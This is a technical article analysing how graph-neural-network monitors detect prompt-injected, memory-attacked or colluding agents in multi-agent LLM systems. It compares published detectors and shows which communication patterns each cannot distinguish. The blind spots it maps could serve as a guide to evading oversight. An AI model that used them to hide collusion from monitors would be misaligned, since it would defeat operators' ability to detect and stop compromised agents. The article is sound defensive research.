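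They designed two tasks to need the extra power. In Box Pushing, ten robots have to clear either one large box or two small ones from a building site. A large box takes eight robots pushing hard in the same direction, and a small one takes four pushing normally. Robots attached to a box can communicate only with adjacent robots, and colour refinement merges the two communication graphs. In Drone Scatter, four drones with identical views of a featureless field have to spread out to find a target. They also used standard tasks such as Predator-Prey, in which agents with limited vision gather at a stationary prey and the extra power isn't necessary. Some of the results:

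| Task, method and measure | Unchanged | Identifiers | 25% noise | 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Pushing, DGN, share cleared | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Box Pushing, IC3Net, share cleared | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Drone Scatter, IC3Net, distance between drones | 7.7 | 14.1 | not run | 11.0 |
| Predator-Prey, CommNet, success rate | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Predator-Prey, IC3Net, success rate | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.45 |

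On Box Pushing, methods with 25% noise averaged higher than the unchanged methods in all six cases, and methods with identifiers did so in five. The gain was clearly larger than the uncertainty only for DGN. Some unchanged methods cleared well over half the boxes, because agents with memory can alternate between normal and hard pushes without knowing which box they have. On Drone Scatter, identifiers worked best. Noise often slowed learning on the standard tasks, and it roughly halved CommNet's success rate on Predator-Prey.

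The drones need to behave differently even though nothing distinguishes them, but a monitor should give equal suspicion scores to two agents with identical records and positions. If the monitor adds random noise, it might flag only one of them by chance.

Even when agents have identifiers, the monitor still needs enough capacity. Drawing on Loukas's work, Morris, Barrett and Pretorius recommend that the message size times the number of layers should grow at least with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the number of agents would at least quadruple that product.

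### What identifiers cost in training data

A graph neural network that is given agent numbers has to learn that the numbering is irrelevant. Six agents can be numbered in 720 ways, but some of these produce the same labelled graph. For example, rotating or reflecting the numbers around a ring leaves the same pairs of numbers connected. Counting only distinct labelled graphs, the ring has 60 numbered versions and the two triangles have 10. A ring of ten agents has 181,440.

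Pellizzoni and colleagues relate this count to how much training data a network needs, using the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way. Models with a higher VC dimension generally need more examples before good results in training carry over to new cases. For networks that match colour refinement, they prove that the VC dimension equals the number of different relabelled graphs, so arbitrary numbering can increase it enormously.

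One test used 1,000 graphs in which every node has three neighbours, and the task was to say whether a graph contains a triangle. A network without identifiers got 49% right on new graphs, no better than guessing. With arbitrary numbering, it got 100% right in training but only 59.8% on new graphs. The numbering had lifted the theoretical limit, but the network had mostly memorised its training set.

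Numbering fewer nodes can reduce the accuracy lost to arbitrary numbering. One scheme first runs a few rounds of colour refinement, then numbers only the nodes that still share a colour with others, in an order derived from the graph where possible. On a set of molecules, a five-layer network scored 83.8% without identifiers, 67.8% with arbitrary numbering and 81.9% with this scheme. On a social-network dataset without node features, the scheme raised accuracy from 56.1% to 79.5%. Agent logs without text are probably closer to the social-network dataset, though these experiments didn't include agent logs.

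Drawing new random identifiers throughout training doesn't reliably teach a network to ignore their values. In *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) gave trained networks the same input with many different sets of random identifiers and measured how often the most common verdict appeared. In one two-class task on molecules, the most common verdict appeared in only 53% of draws on average, so the verdict depended almost entirely on the identifiers. In most of their tests, this consistency fell as training went on.

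The proposed remedy, ICON, runs each training example with two sets of identifiers and penalises differences between the final vectors. The penalty doesn't apply to earlier layers, because a network in which every layer ignores the identifiers' values has no more expressive power than one without identifiers. When deciding whether a node is in a triangle, one architecture scored 75.4% without identifiers, 74.9% with random ones and 88.5% with ICON. On graphs denser than those in training, the scores were 53.7%, 57.0% and 78.2%.

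ICON's success does not contradict the theorem about continuous networks. The theorem requires the same verdict even when identifiers are almost equal, but Bechler-Speicher and colleagues gave each node 64 random numbers, and two such lists are almost never close. A builder who needs identifiers should therefore keep them well apart, penalise dependence on their values, and renumber the agents in test logs to check that the scores stay the same.

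### Message types, weights and times

Links can have colours too, such as direction, and the earlier rule for labelled links also covers message types, weights and times. Suppose the links in the ring of six alternate between task messages and review messages, so that each agent has one link of each type. The triangles cannot be labelled this way, because three agents cannot be split into pairs joined by task links. A monitor that reads message types can therefore tell the graphs apart in the first round.

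Many graph neural networks multiply each neighbour's vector h by the weight of the link and then sum the results, which can lose information about individual weights. If the weight is the number of messages, one neighbour that sent two messages contributes 2 × h, the same as two identical neighbours that sent one message each. Colour refinement with weights as labels separates these cases. A network can also separate them if it passes each weight and neighbour's vector together through an MLP before the sum.

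Message times can distinguish a one-way circle of six agents from two one-way circles of three, which the monitor can't tell apart from message direction alone. In the first system, six agents pass one message each around a circle, at times 1 to 6. In the second, agents 1, 2 and 3 pass messages around their own circle at times 1 to 3, and agents 4, 5 and 6 do the same at times 4 to 6. The agent that receives at time 3 sends at time 4 in the large circle but at time 1 in the small one, so one round is enough to separate the systems. It would also be enough to record only whether each agent received a message before sending one, since five agents did in the large circle and four did across the two small ones.

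A temporal message-passing network can use the order of messages without having their times as features. It processes the log from start to finish and updates an agent whenever that agent receives a message. For example, every agent could start at 0, with each recipient's number becoming one more than the sender's current number. The agents in the large circle would end with the numbers 1 to 6, which a readout sums to 21. The agents in each small circle would end with 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 12 across both circles.

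The limit for such networks comes from running colour refinement along the log:

c_i(t) = ( c_i(t−1), {{ ( λ, c_j(t−1) ) : j sends to i at time t }} )

Here λ is the message's label, such as its type. Two agents with equal final colours have equal vectors, by the same induction as before but over time steps instead of layers. After a single pass through the log, an agent's colour now describes every chain of messages, of any length, that could have influenced it.

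Given enough layers, an ordinary message-passing network whose links are labeled with times and directions can separate everything that this forward pass separates. Each layer can reproduce one time step, because the labels identify which messages arrived then. The network can also update a sender's vector with what the recipient did after receiving a message, which a single forward pass can't do. However, the forward pass doesn't need an extra layer for each step in a long chain.

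Timing doesn't help either kind of network if identical agents all send messages at the same times, for example when a template makes every agent report at the end of each round. Exact clock times can also act as identifiers, because they are nearly unique and change with every run. The gaps between messages, or the order of messages, are safer features because they stay the same if the whole run starts an hour later.

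Even with the order of messages, a monitor may be unable to tell a relay from a back-and-forth exchange. In the counting example, a count of 3 can come from information passing through four different agents, or from two agents taking turns to send three messages in total.

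## Checking existing detectors component by component

The proof of the limit covers a detector that has no inputs beyond its listed features, updates every agent in the same way and ignores the order of neighbours. Papers on detectors seldom state whether these conditions hold, but readers can usually tell from the description of the architecture.

### What to look up in a paper

1. Inputs. List everything the network receives about each agent and link, and use it as the starting colours. Look for agent numbers and for precomputed counts, such as the number of triangles around an agent, because these can separate merged graphs before the network runs.
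2. Aggregation. The proof covers sums, means, maxima and attention. It doesn't cover a function that processes the neighbours in the order of the log. Check also which neighbours count, and whether an agent's own vector enters its update.
3. Number of layers. This is the number of rounds of refinement to run.
4. Score. The proof covers any function of an agent's final vector and the unordered collection of everyone's final vectors. This includes an average over the group, a ranking, and an agent's similarity to the rest.
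5. Everything else. A search for groups of mutually linked agents, a language model that reads the log, or a rule that removes an agent and starts again may fall outside the proof.

If the proof covers every component on the list, running colour refinement on the inputs shows the limit of what the whole detector can distinguish. If the proof leaves out a component, the builder can test that component on two graphs that colour refinement can't tell apart, such as the ring of six and the two triangles, to see whether it separates them.

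Repeating the check as if all agents had written the same text shows what the graph contributes when the text cannot be used to tell the agents apart.

### G-Safeguard

G-Safeguard, the detector of Wang and colleagues, gives each agent an embedding of everything it has written so far. Each link gets a single vector pooled from the embeddings of the messages sent over it. The update rule is:

h_i(l+1) = COMB( h_i(l), AGG{ ψ( h_j(l), e_ij ) : j sends to i } )

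Here e_ij is the link's vector, and ψ is a learned function that merges it with the sender's vector before AGG combines the results. This keeps each message together with its sender. The detector has no readout, and a small classifier turns each agent's final vector into a probability that an attacker controls that agent.

G-Safeguard is an ordinary message-passing network, since the proof covers each of its steps. In practice, its inputs remove the limit because agents rarely write exactly the same text. Some test prompts also give each agent its number, so the text may contain an arbitrary identifier, and the renumbering check from the previous section applies.

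G-Safeguard's rule collects only from senders, so an agent that receives no messages is scored on its own text alone, however many agents it writes to. The earlier pattern "sends to at least three agents that each receive from a flagged agent" needs sums over both incoming and outgoing links, so G-Safeguard can't detect it from the links. The paper also doesn't give the number of layers, so a buyer would have to ask for it.

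Wang and colleagues trained the detector on groups of eight agents and applied it unchanged to groups of 20 to 80. They cut the outgoing links of every agent it flagged and measured the share of agents that behaved wrongly after three rounds. With 20 agents, the detector reduced this share from 25.9% to zero, and with 65 agents, from 50.8% to 11.5%. But when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the attack came through their tools, the share was higher with the detector than without it, for example 25.0% compared with 16.7% in a star network.

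### BlindGuard without text

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train a detector without any examples of attacks. They add random noise to the embeddings of some normal agents and train the network to keep these apart from the rest. For each agent i, the network joins three vectors end to end:

- the embedding x_i of the agent's own response
- a neighbourhood average, the sum of Â_ij · x_j over its neighbours j
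- the average embedding of the whole group

An MLP turns the result into a vector z_i. Agent i's suspicion score is the negative of the average cosine similarity between z_i and the vectors of all agents in the group, including i itself. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction. BlindGuard flags the three agents with the highest scores, since the tests always had three attackers.

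The proof covers all of this. The neighbourhood average is one layer of message passing, the group average is a readout fed back to every agent, and the score compares an agent's vector with the collection of all vectors.

Now suppose that every agent has the same embedding x. The agent's own vector and the group average are then both x, and the neighbourhood average is x multiplied by the sum of the weights Â_ij. The paper calls Â the normalised adjacency matrix, which could mean either of two common choices. Row normalisation divides by the number of neighbours d_i, and symmetric normalisation divides by √(d_i · d_j). The sums of the weights are:

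| Graph | Row normalisation | Symmetric normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of six | 1 for everyone | 1 for everyone |
| Two triangles | 1 for everyone | 1 for everyone |
| Chain of six | 1 for everyone | 0.71 at the ends, 1.21 next to them, 1 in the middle |
| Lead with seven subagents | 1 for everyone | 2.65 for the lead, 0.38 for each subagent |

With row normalisation, all agents have the same vector and a score of −1 on any graph where each agent has at least one contact. BlindGuard then can't distinguish a chain from a star, which colour refinement separates in one round. It still flags three agents, but since all scores are equal, the choice depends on something arbitrary, such as their order in a list.

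Symmetric normalisation, which the GCN also uses, keeps more of the structure, and a single layer finds all three classes on the chain. But on a regular graph, each of an agent's d contacts contributes 1/d, so the total is always d × 1/d = 1 and every regular graph looks the same.

On a star, symmetric normalisation also makes the lead look suspicious. If the cosine similarity between the lead's vector and a subagent's is 0.5, the lead scores −(1 + 7 × 0.5) / 8 = −0.56 and each subagent scores −(7 + 0.5) / 8 = −0.94. The lead ranks as the most suspicious only because no other agent has its position. Miao and colleagues describe a case in which BlindGuard flagged the honest agent at the centre of a star, although that agent's text may have been the reason.

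In the experiments the agents' texts did differ, and one comparison suggests how much of the work the text did. Miao and colleagues removed the network and applied the same similarity score to the raw embeddings. These are the AUROCs on commonsense questions, for prompt injection (planted instructions) and memory attacks (false information in an agent's memory):

| Topology | Injection, text only | Injection, BlindGuard | Memory, text only | Memory, BlindGuard |
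|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Tree | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Star | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The network adds one to five points for memory attacks, and it does slightly worse than using the text alone on random graphs under prompt injection. Even the large gain on star graphs can't all be due to the graph structure, because the comparison that removes the network also removes the training.

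### Detectors that reconstruct normal behaviour

GUARDIAN and SAIGuard learn from a group's own interactions or from harmless runs. A decoder tries to reconstruct each agent's vector from the network's output, and the detector treats a large error as suspicious.

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) and *PropGuard* (2026) both give each agent a separate node for every round of the discussion. GUARDIAN embeds the agent's responses, runs two GCN layers over the links, and combines the rounds with a Transformer. The proof covers this design if colour refinement runs on the same graph, with a special type of link between an agent's nodes in different rounds.

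GUARDIAN's second decoder predicts the probability p of a link between each pair of agents, and the detector compares these predictions with the actual links. This might seem to escape the limit, because the actual links enter the calculation again after message passing. It doesn't, provided that p depends only on the two agents' vectors. In the ring and the two triangles, all vectors are equal if the text is, so p is the same for every pair. GUARDIAN's formula runs over all 36 ordered pairs, including each agent with itself, and 12 of these have a link in either graph. With p = 0.4, for example, the average loss is the same for both graphs:

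−( 12 × ln 0.4 + 24 × ln 0.6 ) / 36 = 0.65

The same holds for any merged pair, because colour refinement fixes how many agents of each colour an agent is and isn't in contact with, and the loss depends only on those counts.

After each round, GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest anomaly score and continues with the others, a step the proof does not cover. Removing any agent from the ring leaves a chain of five, while removing one from the triangles leaves a triangle and a pair. Colour refinement distinguishes these in its second round, because the two agents with only one contact are connected to each other in the pair but not in the chain. The removal reveals a difference that the network missed, but if all scores were tied, the operator loses an agent for no reason.

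The tests were unlikely to show any effect of the limit, because most groups had four agents and colour refinement identifies every undirected graph with up to five nodes. They do show that more history isn't always better. On maths problems with GPT-3.5-turbo, groups of four agents gave 56.2% correct answers with the full GUARDIAN and 49.3% with a version that ignored earlier rounds. With seven agents, the full version gave 45.5% and the version without history gave 53.2%.

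*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each message before it reaches its recipient. It appends the message's embedding to the recipient's vector and zeros to every other agent's, runs a graph neural network, and computes reconstruction errors for each agent and for the pooled group vector. If any error is far above its usual range, it blocks the message or has the sender rewrite it.

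Appending the message marks its recipient. Marking one agent was enough to separate the ring from the triangles in the previous section, but here it depends on a detail of the update rule. The formula in the paper computes an agent's new vector from its neighbours' vectors alone, without its own. Suppose the recipient starts at 1, the others start at 0, and each layer takes a sum:

| After two layers | Ring of six | Two triangles |
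|---|---|---|
| Own number left out | 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Own number included | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 |

If the update leaves out an agent's own vector, the network can't tell the two groups apart, however many layers it has. An agent's result after k layers depends only on where walks of exactly k steps from that agent end. In the ring, half the agents can reach the recipient in exactly k steps and half can't, and these halves match the triangle with the recipient and the triangle without it. Including the agent's own vector solves the problem, and many graph neural networks do so by linking each agent to itself. Builders can check the code for this. SAIGuard's parallel version also feeds in messages for all agents at once, so a message that everyone receives no longer distinguishes any agent from the others.

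In reported tests on groups of eight agents with three attacks, averaged over four attack types, 34.6% of attacks succeeded without a defence, compared with 17.4% with G-Safeguard, 16.5% with XG-Guard, the detector from Pan and colleagues, and 5.4% with SAIGuard. XG-Guard's word embeddings make it less likely that two agents start with equal vectors. SAIGuard's lead may owe more to timing than to its network, since it stops a message before anyone acts on it, while the others respond after an agent has misbehaved. When Shi and colleagues removed the step that simulates communication over the graph, the F1 score for spotting harmful messages dropped only from 98.7% to 96.0%.

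### GroupGuard's search for cliques

Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, aim at collusion directly. They describe three forms of it:

- false consensus, where colluders endorse each other so that a wrong answer looks popular
- targeted suppression, where they jointly discredit one agent
- group exclusion, where they reject whatever outsiders propose

An auditor, which is itself a language model, labels every message as support, question or information, and these labels become types of link.

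To find a false consensus, GroupGuard keeps only the support links and searches for tightly connected communities, using a method that Palla and colleagues published in 2005. A k-clique is a set of k agents that are all linked to each other. Two k-cliques are adjacent if they share k − 1 agents, and a community consists of all the agents in a series of adjacent k-cliques. An agent can belong to several communities.

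This search is not a form of message passing, because it checks whether an agent's contacts also contact each other. With k = 3, it finds no community in a ring of six and two communities in a pair of triangles. It also distinguishes the merged systems in which a lead directs six subagents. If the subagents form a ring, neighbouring triangles share the lead and one subagent, so all seven agents form one community. If the subagents form two triangles, the search finds two communities of four that share only the lead.

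However, the search can't replace message passing. With k = 3, it finds nothing in a chain or a star, so it can't tell them apart, although colour refinement can. It also finds nothing in the two joined rings of four or in the ring of eight with an extra link, since neither contains a triangle.

GroupGuard then scores each community C by how much its members support each other and how much they question outsiders:

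suspicion(C) = 0.5 × (support within C) / (|C| · (|C| − 1)) + 0.5 × (questioning of outsiders) / (|C| · number of outsiders)

|C| is the number of agents in C, and each denominator counts the possible links. Honest agents who agree with each other and challenge a mistaken colleague would score high too. GroupGuard therefore doesn't rely on this score alone. It puts multiple-choice questions to the suspects, chosen because agents known to be malicious answered them differently from honest ones in simulations. The answers are new data that no interaction graph contains, so the limit says nothing about this step.

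For false consensus among agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1, the detection accuracies were:

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GroupGuard, monitoring alone | 63.40% |
| GroupGuard, monitoring and active probing | 83.20% |
| G-Safeguard | 82.44% |

GroupGuard's monitoring layer, which contains the clique search, performed far worse than G-Safeguard, whose network is subject to the limit. By default, two of the five agents were attackers. If accuracy counts agents, a detector that never flags anyone would score 60%, only 3.4 points below the monitoring layer's 63.40%. Most of GroupGuard's accuracy came from the probing. Even with probing, its average across datasets was within 2.4 points of G-Safeguard's for every combination of attack and model.

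Testing on a group of five agents with two attackers gives little evidence about whether clique search works. Two attackers can't form a clique of three, so any such clique that contains both also contains an honest agent. With k = 2, a community is a connected part of the support graph, and a single endorsement is enough to add an honest agent to it. The paper's list of settings doesn't include k. If support links are undirected, the search also adds nothing to a verdict on the whole group at this size, because colour refinement already identifies every undirected graph of five agents.

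False consensus was detected with 91.0% accuracy in a star topology, compared with 83.2% when every agent could talk to every other. If agents can only support those they communicate with, a star contains no clique of three, so cliques of that size can't explain the higher accuracy.

A similar problem affects the rule for targeted suppression. GroupGuard treats an agent as a victim only if, among other conditions, the questioning aimed at it is more than two standard deviations above the average. Among five numbers, none can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, even if one agent receives all the questioning. Tao and colleagues also tried higher thresholds, and accuracy changed little, from 85.4% at two standard deviations to 84.3% at three and 84.7% at four. If they calculated the average over a single group of five, the rule could never have fired at any of these thresholds,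 and the detections must have come from another part of the system.

They also tested groups of 10 and 20 agents. The three accuracies reported for 20 agents (83.2%, 85.4% and 88.0%) are identical to the detection accuracies for five agents on DeepSeek-V3.1, which is a good reason to ask for the underlying data. A better test of clique search would compare coalitions of at least three agents with honest groups that colour refinement can't tell apart from them. The two closed cells and the cube from earlier are one such pair.

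### A language model that reads the graph

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) records agents and tools as nodes, and messages and tool calls as timestamped links. A language model, rather than a graph neural network, then checks the nodes, links and paths against security policies.

The proof doesn't cover this detector, because the log names the agents and lists events in order. A language model can follow a name from one entry to the next, so it could in principle distinguish a relay through four agents from a message that went around a triangle of agents, though it isn't guaranteed to. A builder should check that renaming the agents in a log doesn't change the result.

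He and colleagues tried the system on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent system from Microsoft, and report that it detected collusion and other problems. Two case studies can show that such detection is possible, but not how often it fails. The proof also doesn't cover detectors that read the models' internal activations, such as the one Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Agents Go Rogue*.

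### A failure that the limit cannot explain

Miao and colleagues tested how well detectors cope with an unfamiliar attack. They trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and then tested it on memory attacks, using commonsense questions in both cases. The table compares the AUROCs with those from the main experiments, where G-Safeguard had labelled attacks to learn from:

| Topology | G-Safeguard, main experiments | G-Safeguard, unfamiliar attack | BlindGuard, unfamiliar attack |
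|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Tree | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Star | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The limit can't be the cause on chains, trees and stars, because colour refinement identifies all of them. By itself, this rules out the limit only for verdicts on whole groups, since without text the subagents in a star still share a colour. But the agents wrote text, and the same architecture reached at least 0.94 on the same attack and topologies. So some weights do separate attackers from honest agents, and training on prompt injection didn't produce them.

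BlindGuard's network is in theory the less expressive of the two, since it takes only a single neighbourhood average, yet it performed better on the unfamiliar attack. An operator who sees a drop in performance like G-Safeguard's should check the training data first, because a more expressive network trained on the same examples could learn the same narrow rule.

The tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku point the same way, since G-Safeguard made matters worse there on chains, trees and stars too.

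### The detectors side by side

The last column assumes that all agents write the same text and that the log records no names or times, except for SentinelAgent, which needs them.

| Detector | Inputs | Aggregation | Score | Steps outside the proof | Ring of six against two triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Text on agents and links | From senders only, number of layers not given | Each agent | None | Not separated |
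| BlindGuard | Text on agents | One neighbourhood average and one group average | Each agent's similarity to the group | None | Not separated |
| GUARDIAN | Text on agents, by round | Two GCN layers, then attention over rounds | Reconstruction errors | Removing an agent and continuing | Separated only after a removal |
| SAIGuard | Text on agents, plus the incoming message | Several layers | Reconstruction errors for agents and group | None, but the message marks its recipient | Separable if only one agent is marked and updates include its own vector |
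| GroupGuard | Message labels from a language model | None | Communities and suspected victims | Clique search and active probing | Separated by cliques of three |
| SentinelAgent | Text, names, times and tool calls | None | A language model's verdict | The language model | Possible, but not guaranteed |

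## Choosing a component that goes beyond the limit

Most of the detectors compared above can't separate the ring of six from the two triangles when all agents write the same text. If an operator cares about such patterns, the builder can add a component that separates more graphs than colour refinement does. *Demystifying Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks* (Besta, Scheidl and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 100 designs and notes that "higher-order" is used in so many senses that it is unclear how to compare the designs, so a buyer should ask what a product computes.

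Veličković (2022), in *Message Passing All the Way Up*, argues that nearly all such designs amount to ordinary message passing on an altered graph, with extra features, extra nodes or several copies of the original. A builder can therefore find the limits of these designs too, by altering the graph in the same way and running colour refinement on the result.

The table shows how much work each component does for 50 agents with six contacts each. An ordinary layer sends 300 messages on this graph, two for each of its 150 links. The last column lists graphs that each component still cannot tell apart.

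| Component | Work | Still merged |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle counts | 750 checks, once | Two rings of four and a ring of eight |
| Spectral position codes | About 50³ = 125,000 steps, once | Rook's graph and Shrikhande graph |
| Marking each agent in turn | 50 × 300 = 15,000 messages per layer | Rook's graph and Shrikhande graph |
| Network on pairs of agents | 2,500 vectors, 125,000 steps per layer | Rook's graph and Shrikhande graph |
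| Marking every pair in turn | 1,225 × 300 = 367,500 messages per layer | Two graphs of 40 agents |
| Network on trios of agents | 125,000 vectors, 6,250,000 steps per layer | The same two graphs of 40 agents |

### Counting patterns beforehand

The option that takes the least computation is to count the triangles around each agent and add the count to its features. For an agent with six contacts, this means checking which of the 15 pairs of contacts are in contact with each other. Agents in the ring of six get a 0 and agents in the two triangles get a 1, so the graphs differ before the network runs. The same feature separates the two closed cells of four, where every agent gets a 3, from the cube, where every agent gets a 0.

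Counting helps only with the patterns the builder thought to count. A monitor that counts triangles can't tell two rings of four agents from one ring of eight. Counting rings of four separates these, but the monitor still can't tell two rings of five from one ring of ten. Counts are the best choice when the operator can name the pattern, such as three agents who all endorse each other.

### Position codes

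If the operator can't name a pattern but cares about the overall shape of the group, the builder can give each agent a code for its position in the graph.

One simple code is the chance that a random walk returns to its starting agent after a few steps. After three steps, this chance is 0 in the ring of six and 1/4 in a triangle. Another code uses the distances between agents. *How Powerful are K-hop Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2022) studies networks that collect from agents at each distance from one to K. The paper puts the computation at about n² steps for n agents. An agent in the ring has two others at distance two, while an agent in a triangle has none. But distances can't separate the two designs with teams of three, cross-checking and joined triangles, because every agent in both has three contacts and two others at distance two.

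Spectral codes come from the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each agent's number of contacts on the diagonal, −1 for each link and 0 elsewhere. An eigenvector of this matrix gives each agent a number in such a way that applying the matrix only multiplies all the numbers by a constant, the eigenvalue. The eigenvalues alone separate the familiar pair:

- ring of six: 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4
- two triangles: 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3

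The number of zeros is the number of disconnected pieces.

Builders often give each agent its entries in the first few eigenvectors. These entries are partly arbitrary, since flipping all the signs in an eigenvector gives another equally valid one. With eight eigenvectors, the same log can be encoded in at least 256 ways. The ring allows even more because its eigenvalue 1 occurs twice. An agent's two entries for that eigenvalue are the cosine and sine of its angle around the ring, measured from an arbitrary starting point. Such codes work much like arbitrary agent numbers and also require extra training data. The eigenvalues are not arbitrary, so they are the safer input for a verdict on the whole group.

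### Marking the agents under suspicion

A monitor can also mark one agent, run an ordinary network on the marked graph, and repeat this for every agent. To score a pair, it marks one agent and reads the vector the network computes for the other. The *labelling trick* instead marks both. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) describes it as giving the two ends of a possible link their own labels, optionally labelling other nodes too, and then running an ordinary network on the labelled graph.

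Take the two triangles again, with agents 1, 2 and 3 in one and 4, 5 and 6 in the other. Marked agents start at 1 and the rest at 0, and one layer adds each agent's own number to those of its contacts:

| Marked agents | Start | After one layer | Total for the marked agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 and 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
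| 1 and 4 | 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3 and 0, 0, 0 | 9 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 and 1, 1, 1 | 5 |

When only agent 1 is marked, agent 2, which communicates with it, has a 1, and agent 4, which doesn't, has a 0. Marking each agent in turn takes six runs, which is enough to score all 15 pairs, and raises the AUROC for finding the pairs that communicate from 0.5 to 1. When both agents in a pair are marked, the six pairs that communicate score 4 and the nine that don't score 2. The method also works for trios, where the two triangles score 9 and the other 18 trios score 5.

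Recording whether two agents are in contact would also separate partners from strangers, but marks can separate pairs that this record cannot. In the hierarchy with two sub-leads, no two workers are in contact, so the record is the same for every pair of workers. Marking one worker and running two layers gives the other workers under the same sub-lead a 1 and the workers under the other sub-lead a 0.

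Scoring one suspected pair takes one run, so marking is a good choice when another method has produced a short list of suspects. But trying every coalition of two to five agents in a group of 50 would take about 2.4 million runs.

Some methods for scoring pairs need less computation, and Lachi and colleagues rank them by expressive power. NCN runs the network once and adds up the vectors of the contacts that two agents share. This separates partners from strangers in the triangles, since partners share one contact and strangers share none. But in the ring of six, neither neighbours nor agents on opposite sides share any contacts, so NCN gives both kinds of pair the same score. SEAL's distance labels separate them, and SEAL is the most expressive method in the ranking, but it needs a separate run for each pair.

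Marking one agent may also fail to reveal how the others are linked, as the example of the lead with six subagents showed. *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues, 2023) uses that example to refute an earlier published proof that marking the scored node is enough to detect cycles. The lead belongs to rings of five agents only when its subagents form a single ring, and marking the lead doesn't reveal whether they do. A monitor that judges the whole group should therefore mark every agent in turn and pool the results from all the copies.

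As an alternative to marks, Shao and colleagues randomly drop links and node features during training, more often for agents whose colour is common. In link prediction on highly symmetric graphs, their model beat the next best model by up to 42% on synthetic data and 28% on real data. If a monitor also drops links at random when it scores a log, the operator should check how much the scores vary between runs.

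### Networks on pairs, and two graphs that defeat them

A network can also keep a vector for every ordered pair of agents instead of every agent. To update the pair (i, j), it goes through every agent w and reads the vectors of (i, w) and (w, j) together:

h_ij(l+1) = COMB( h_ij(l), AGG{ ( h_iw(l), h_wj(l) ) : w any agent } )

If the network starts with a record of whether each pair of agents is in contact, one layer can count the contacts each pair shares. Two agents in contact share one other contact in a triangle and none in the ring of six, so the network can tell the graphs apart. This network's limit is 2-WL. A network on k-tuples matches k-WL, a test that takes about n^(k+1) · log n steps, according to Lachi and colleagues. Papers on graph learning often number these tests one higher, so a vendor's "3-WL" may be what this reference calls 2-WL.

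2-WL cannot distinguish the 4 by 4 rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. Both have 16 agents, 48 links and 32 triangles. In both, every agent has six contacts, and any two agents share exactly two contacts, whether or not they are in contact themselves. In the rook's graph, the agents sit on a square grid and each talks to everyone in its row and column. Each row and each column is therefore a group of four agents in full contact, giving eight such groups, while the Shrikhande graph has none.

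For any two agents in contact, two of the other 14 agents are contacts of both, three of only the first, three of only the second, and six of neither. For any two agents not in contact, the numbers are two, four, four and four. These counts are the same in both graphs, so 2-WL never splits its starting colours. Both graphs also have the same Laplacian eigenvalues, with 0 appearing once, 4 six times and 8 nine times. Marking agents one at a time also fails, because that method cannot distinguish graphs that 2-WL cannot.

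Marking two agents at once does distinguish the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. If the marked agents are in contact, they share two other contacts. Those two talk to each other in the rook's graph but not in the Shrikhande graph, which has no four agents all in contact with one another. A network can detect this difference in two layers.

*On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman* (Yang, 2026) instead colours pairs of links. Each group of four agents in full contact contains six ordered pairs of links that share no agent, so the rook's graph has 48 such pairs within these groups and the Shrikhande graph has none. The method needs 48² = 2,304 colours, while colouring pairs of agents needs 256. It separated 359 of the 400 pairs of graphs in a benchmark designed to be hard to separate.

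### Why no fixed size of tuple is enough

Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved that for every fixed k, there are different graphs that the k-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test cannot tell apart. The graphs they constructed differ in a way that shows up only when many parts of the graph are considered together. The rook's and Shrikhande graphs are a small, compressed example of this construction.

The rook's graph can also be arranged as four teams of four agents, with a connection between every two teams. Each agent has a setting, 0 or 1, for each of its team's three connections. The number of 1s must be even, so the four agents in a team are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Two agents are in contact exactly when they are in different teams and have the same setting for the connection between those teams. Reversing this rule for one of the six connections, so that agents there are in contact when their settings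 differ, gives the Shrikhande graph.

A group of four agents in full contact needs one agent from each team. The second graph has no such group. If it did, each of the five ordinary connections would contribute either 0 or 2 to the group's total number of 1s, and the reversed one would contribute 1, so the total would be odd. But every agent has an even number of 1s, so the total must be even.

The reversal also has no fixed location. Flipping the same two settings for everyone in a team only swaps the agents' names, but it moves a reversal from one of those connections to the other. A test that compares only a few agents at a time therefore can't detect the reversal, because it could always be somewhere else. With more teams and enough connections between them, a test has to compare more agents at once. Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved that k-WL cannot distinguish some pairs of graphs whose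 size grows only in proportion to k. Yang reports that 3-WL cannot distinguish a pair built on five teams, which comes to 40 agents per graph in this form.

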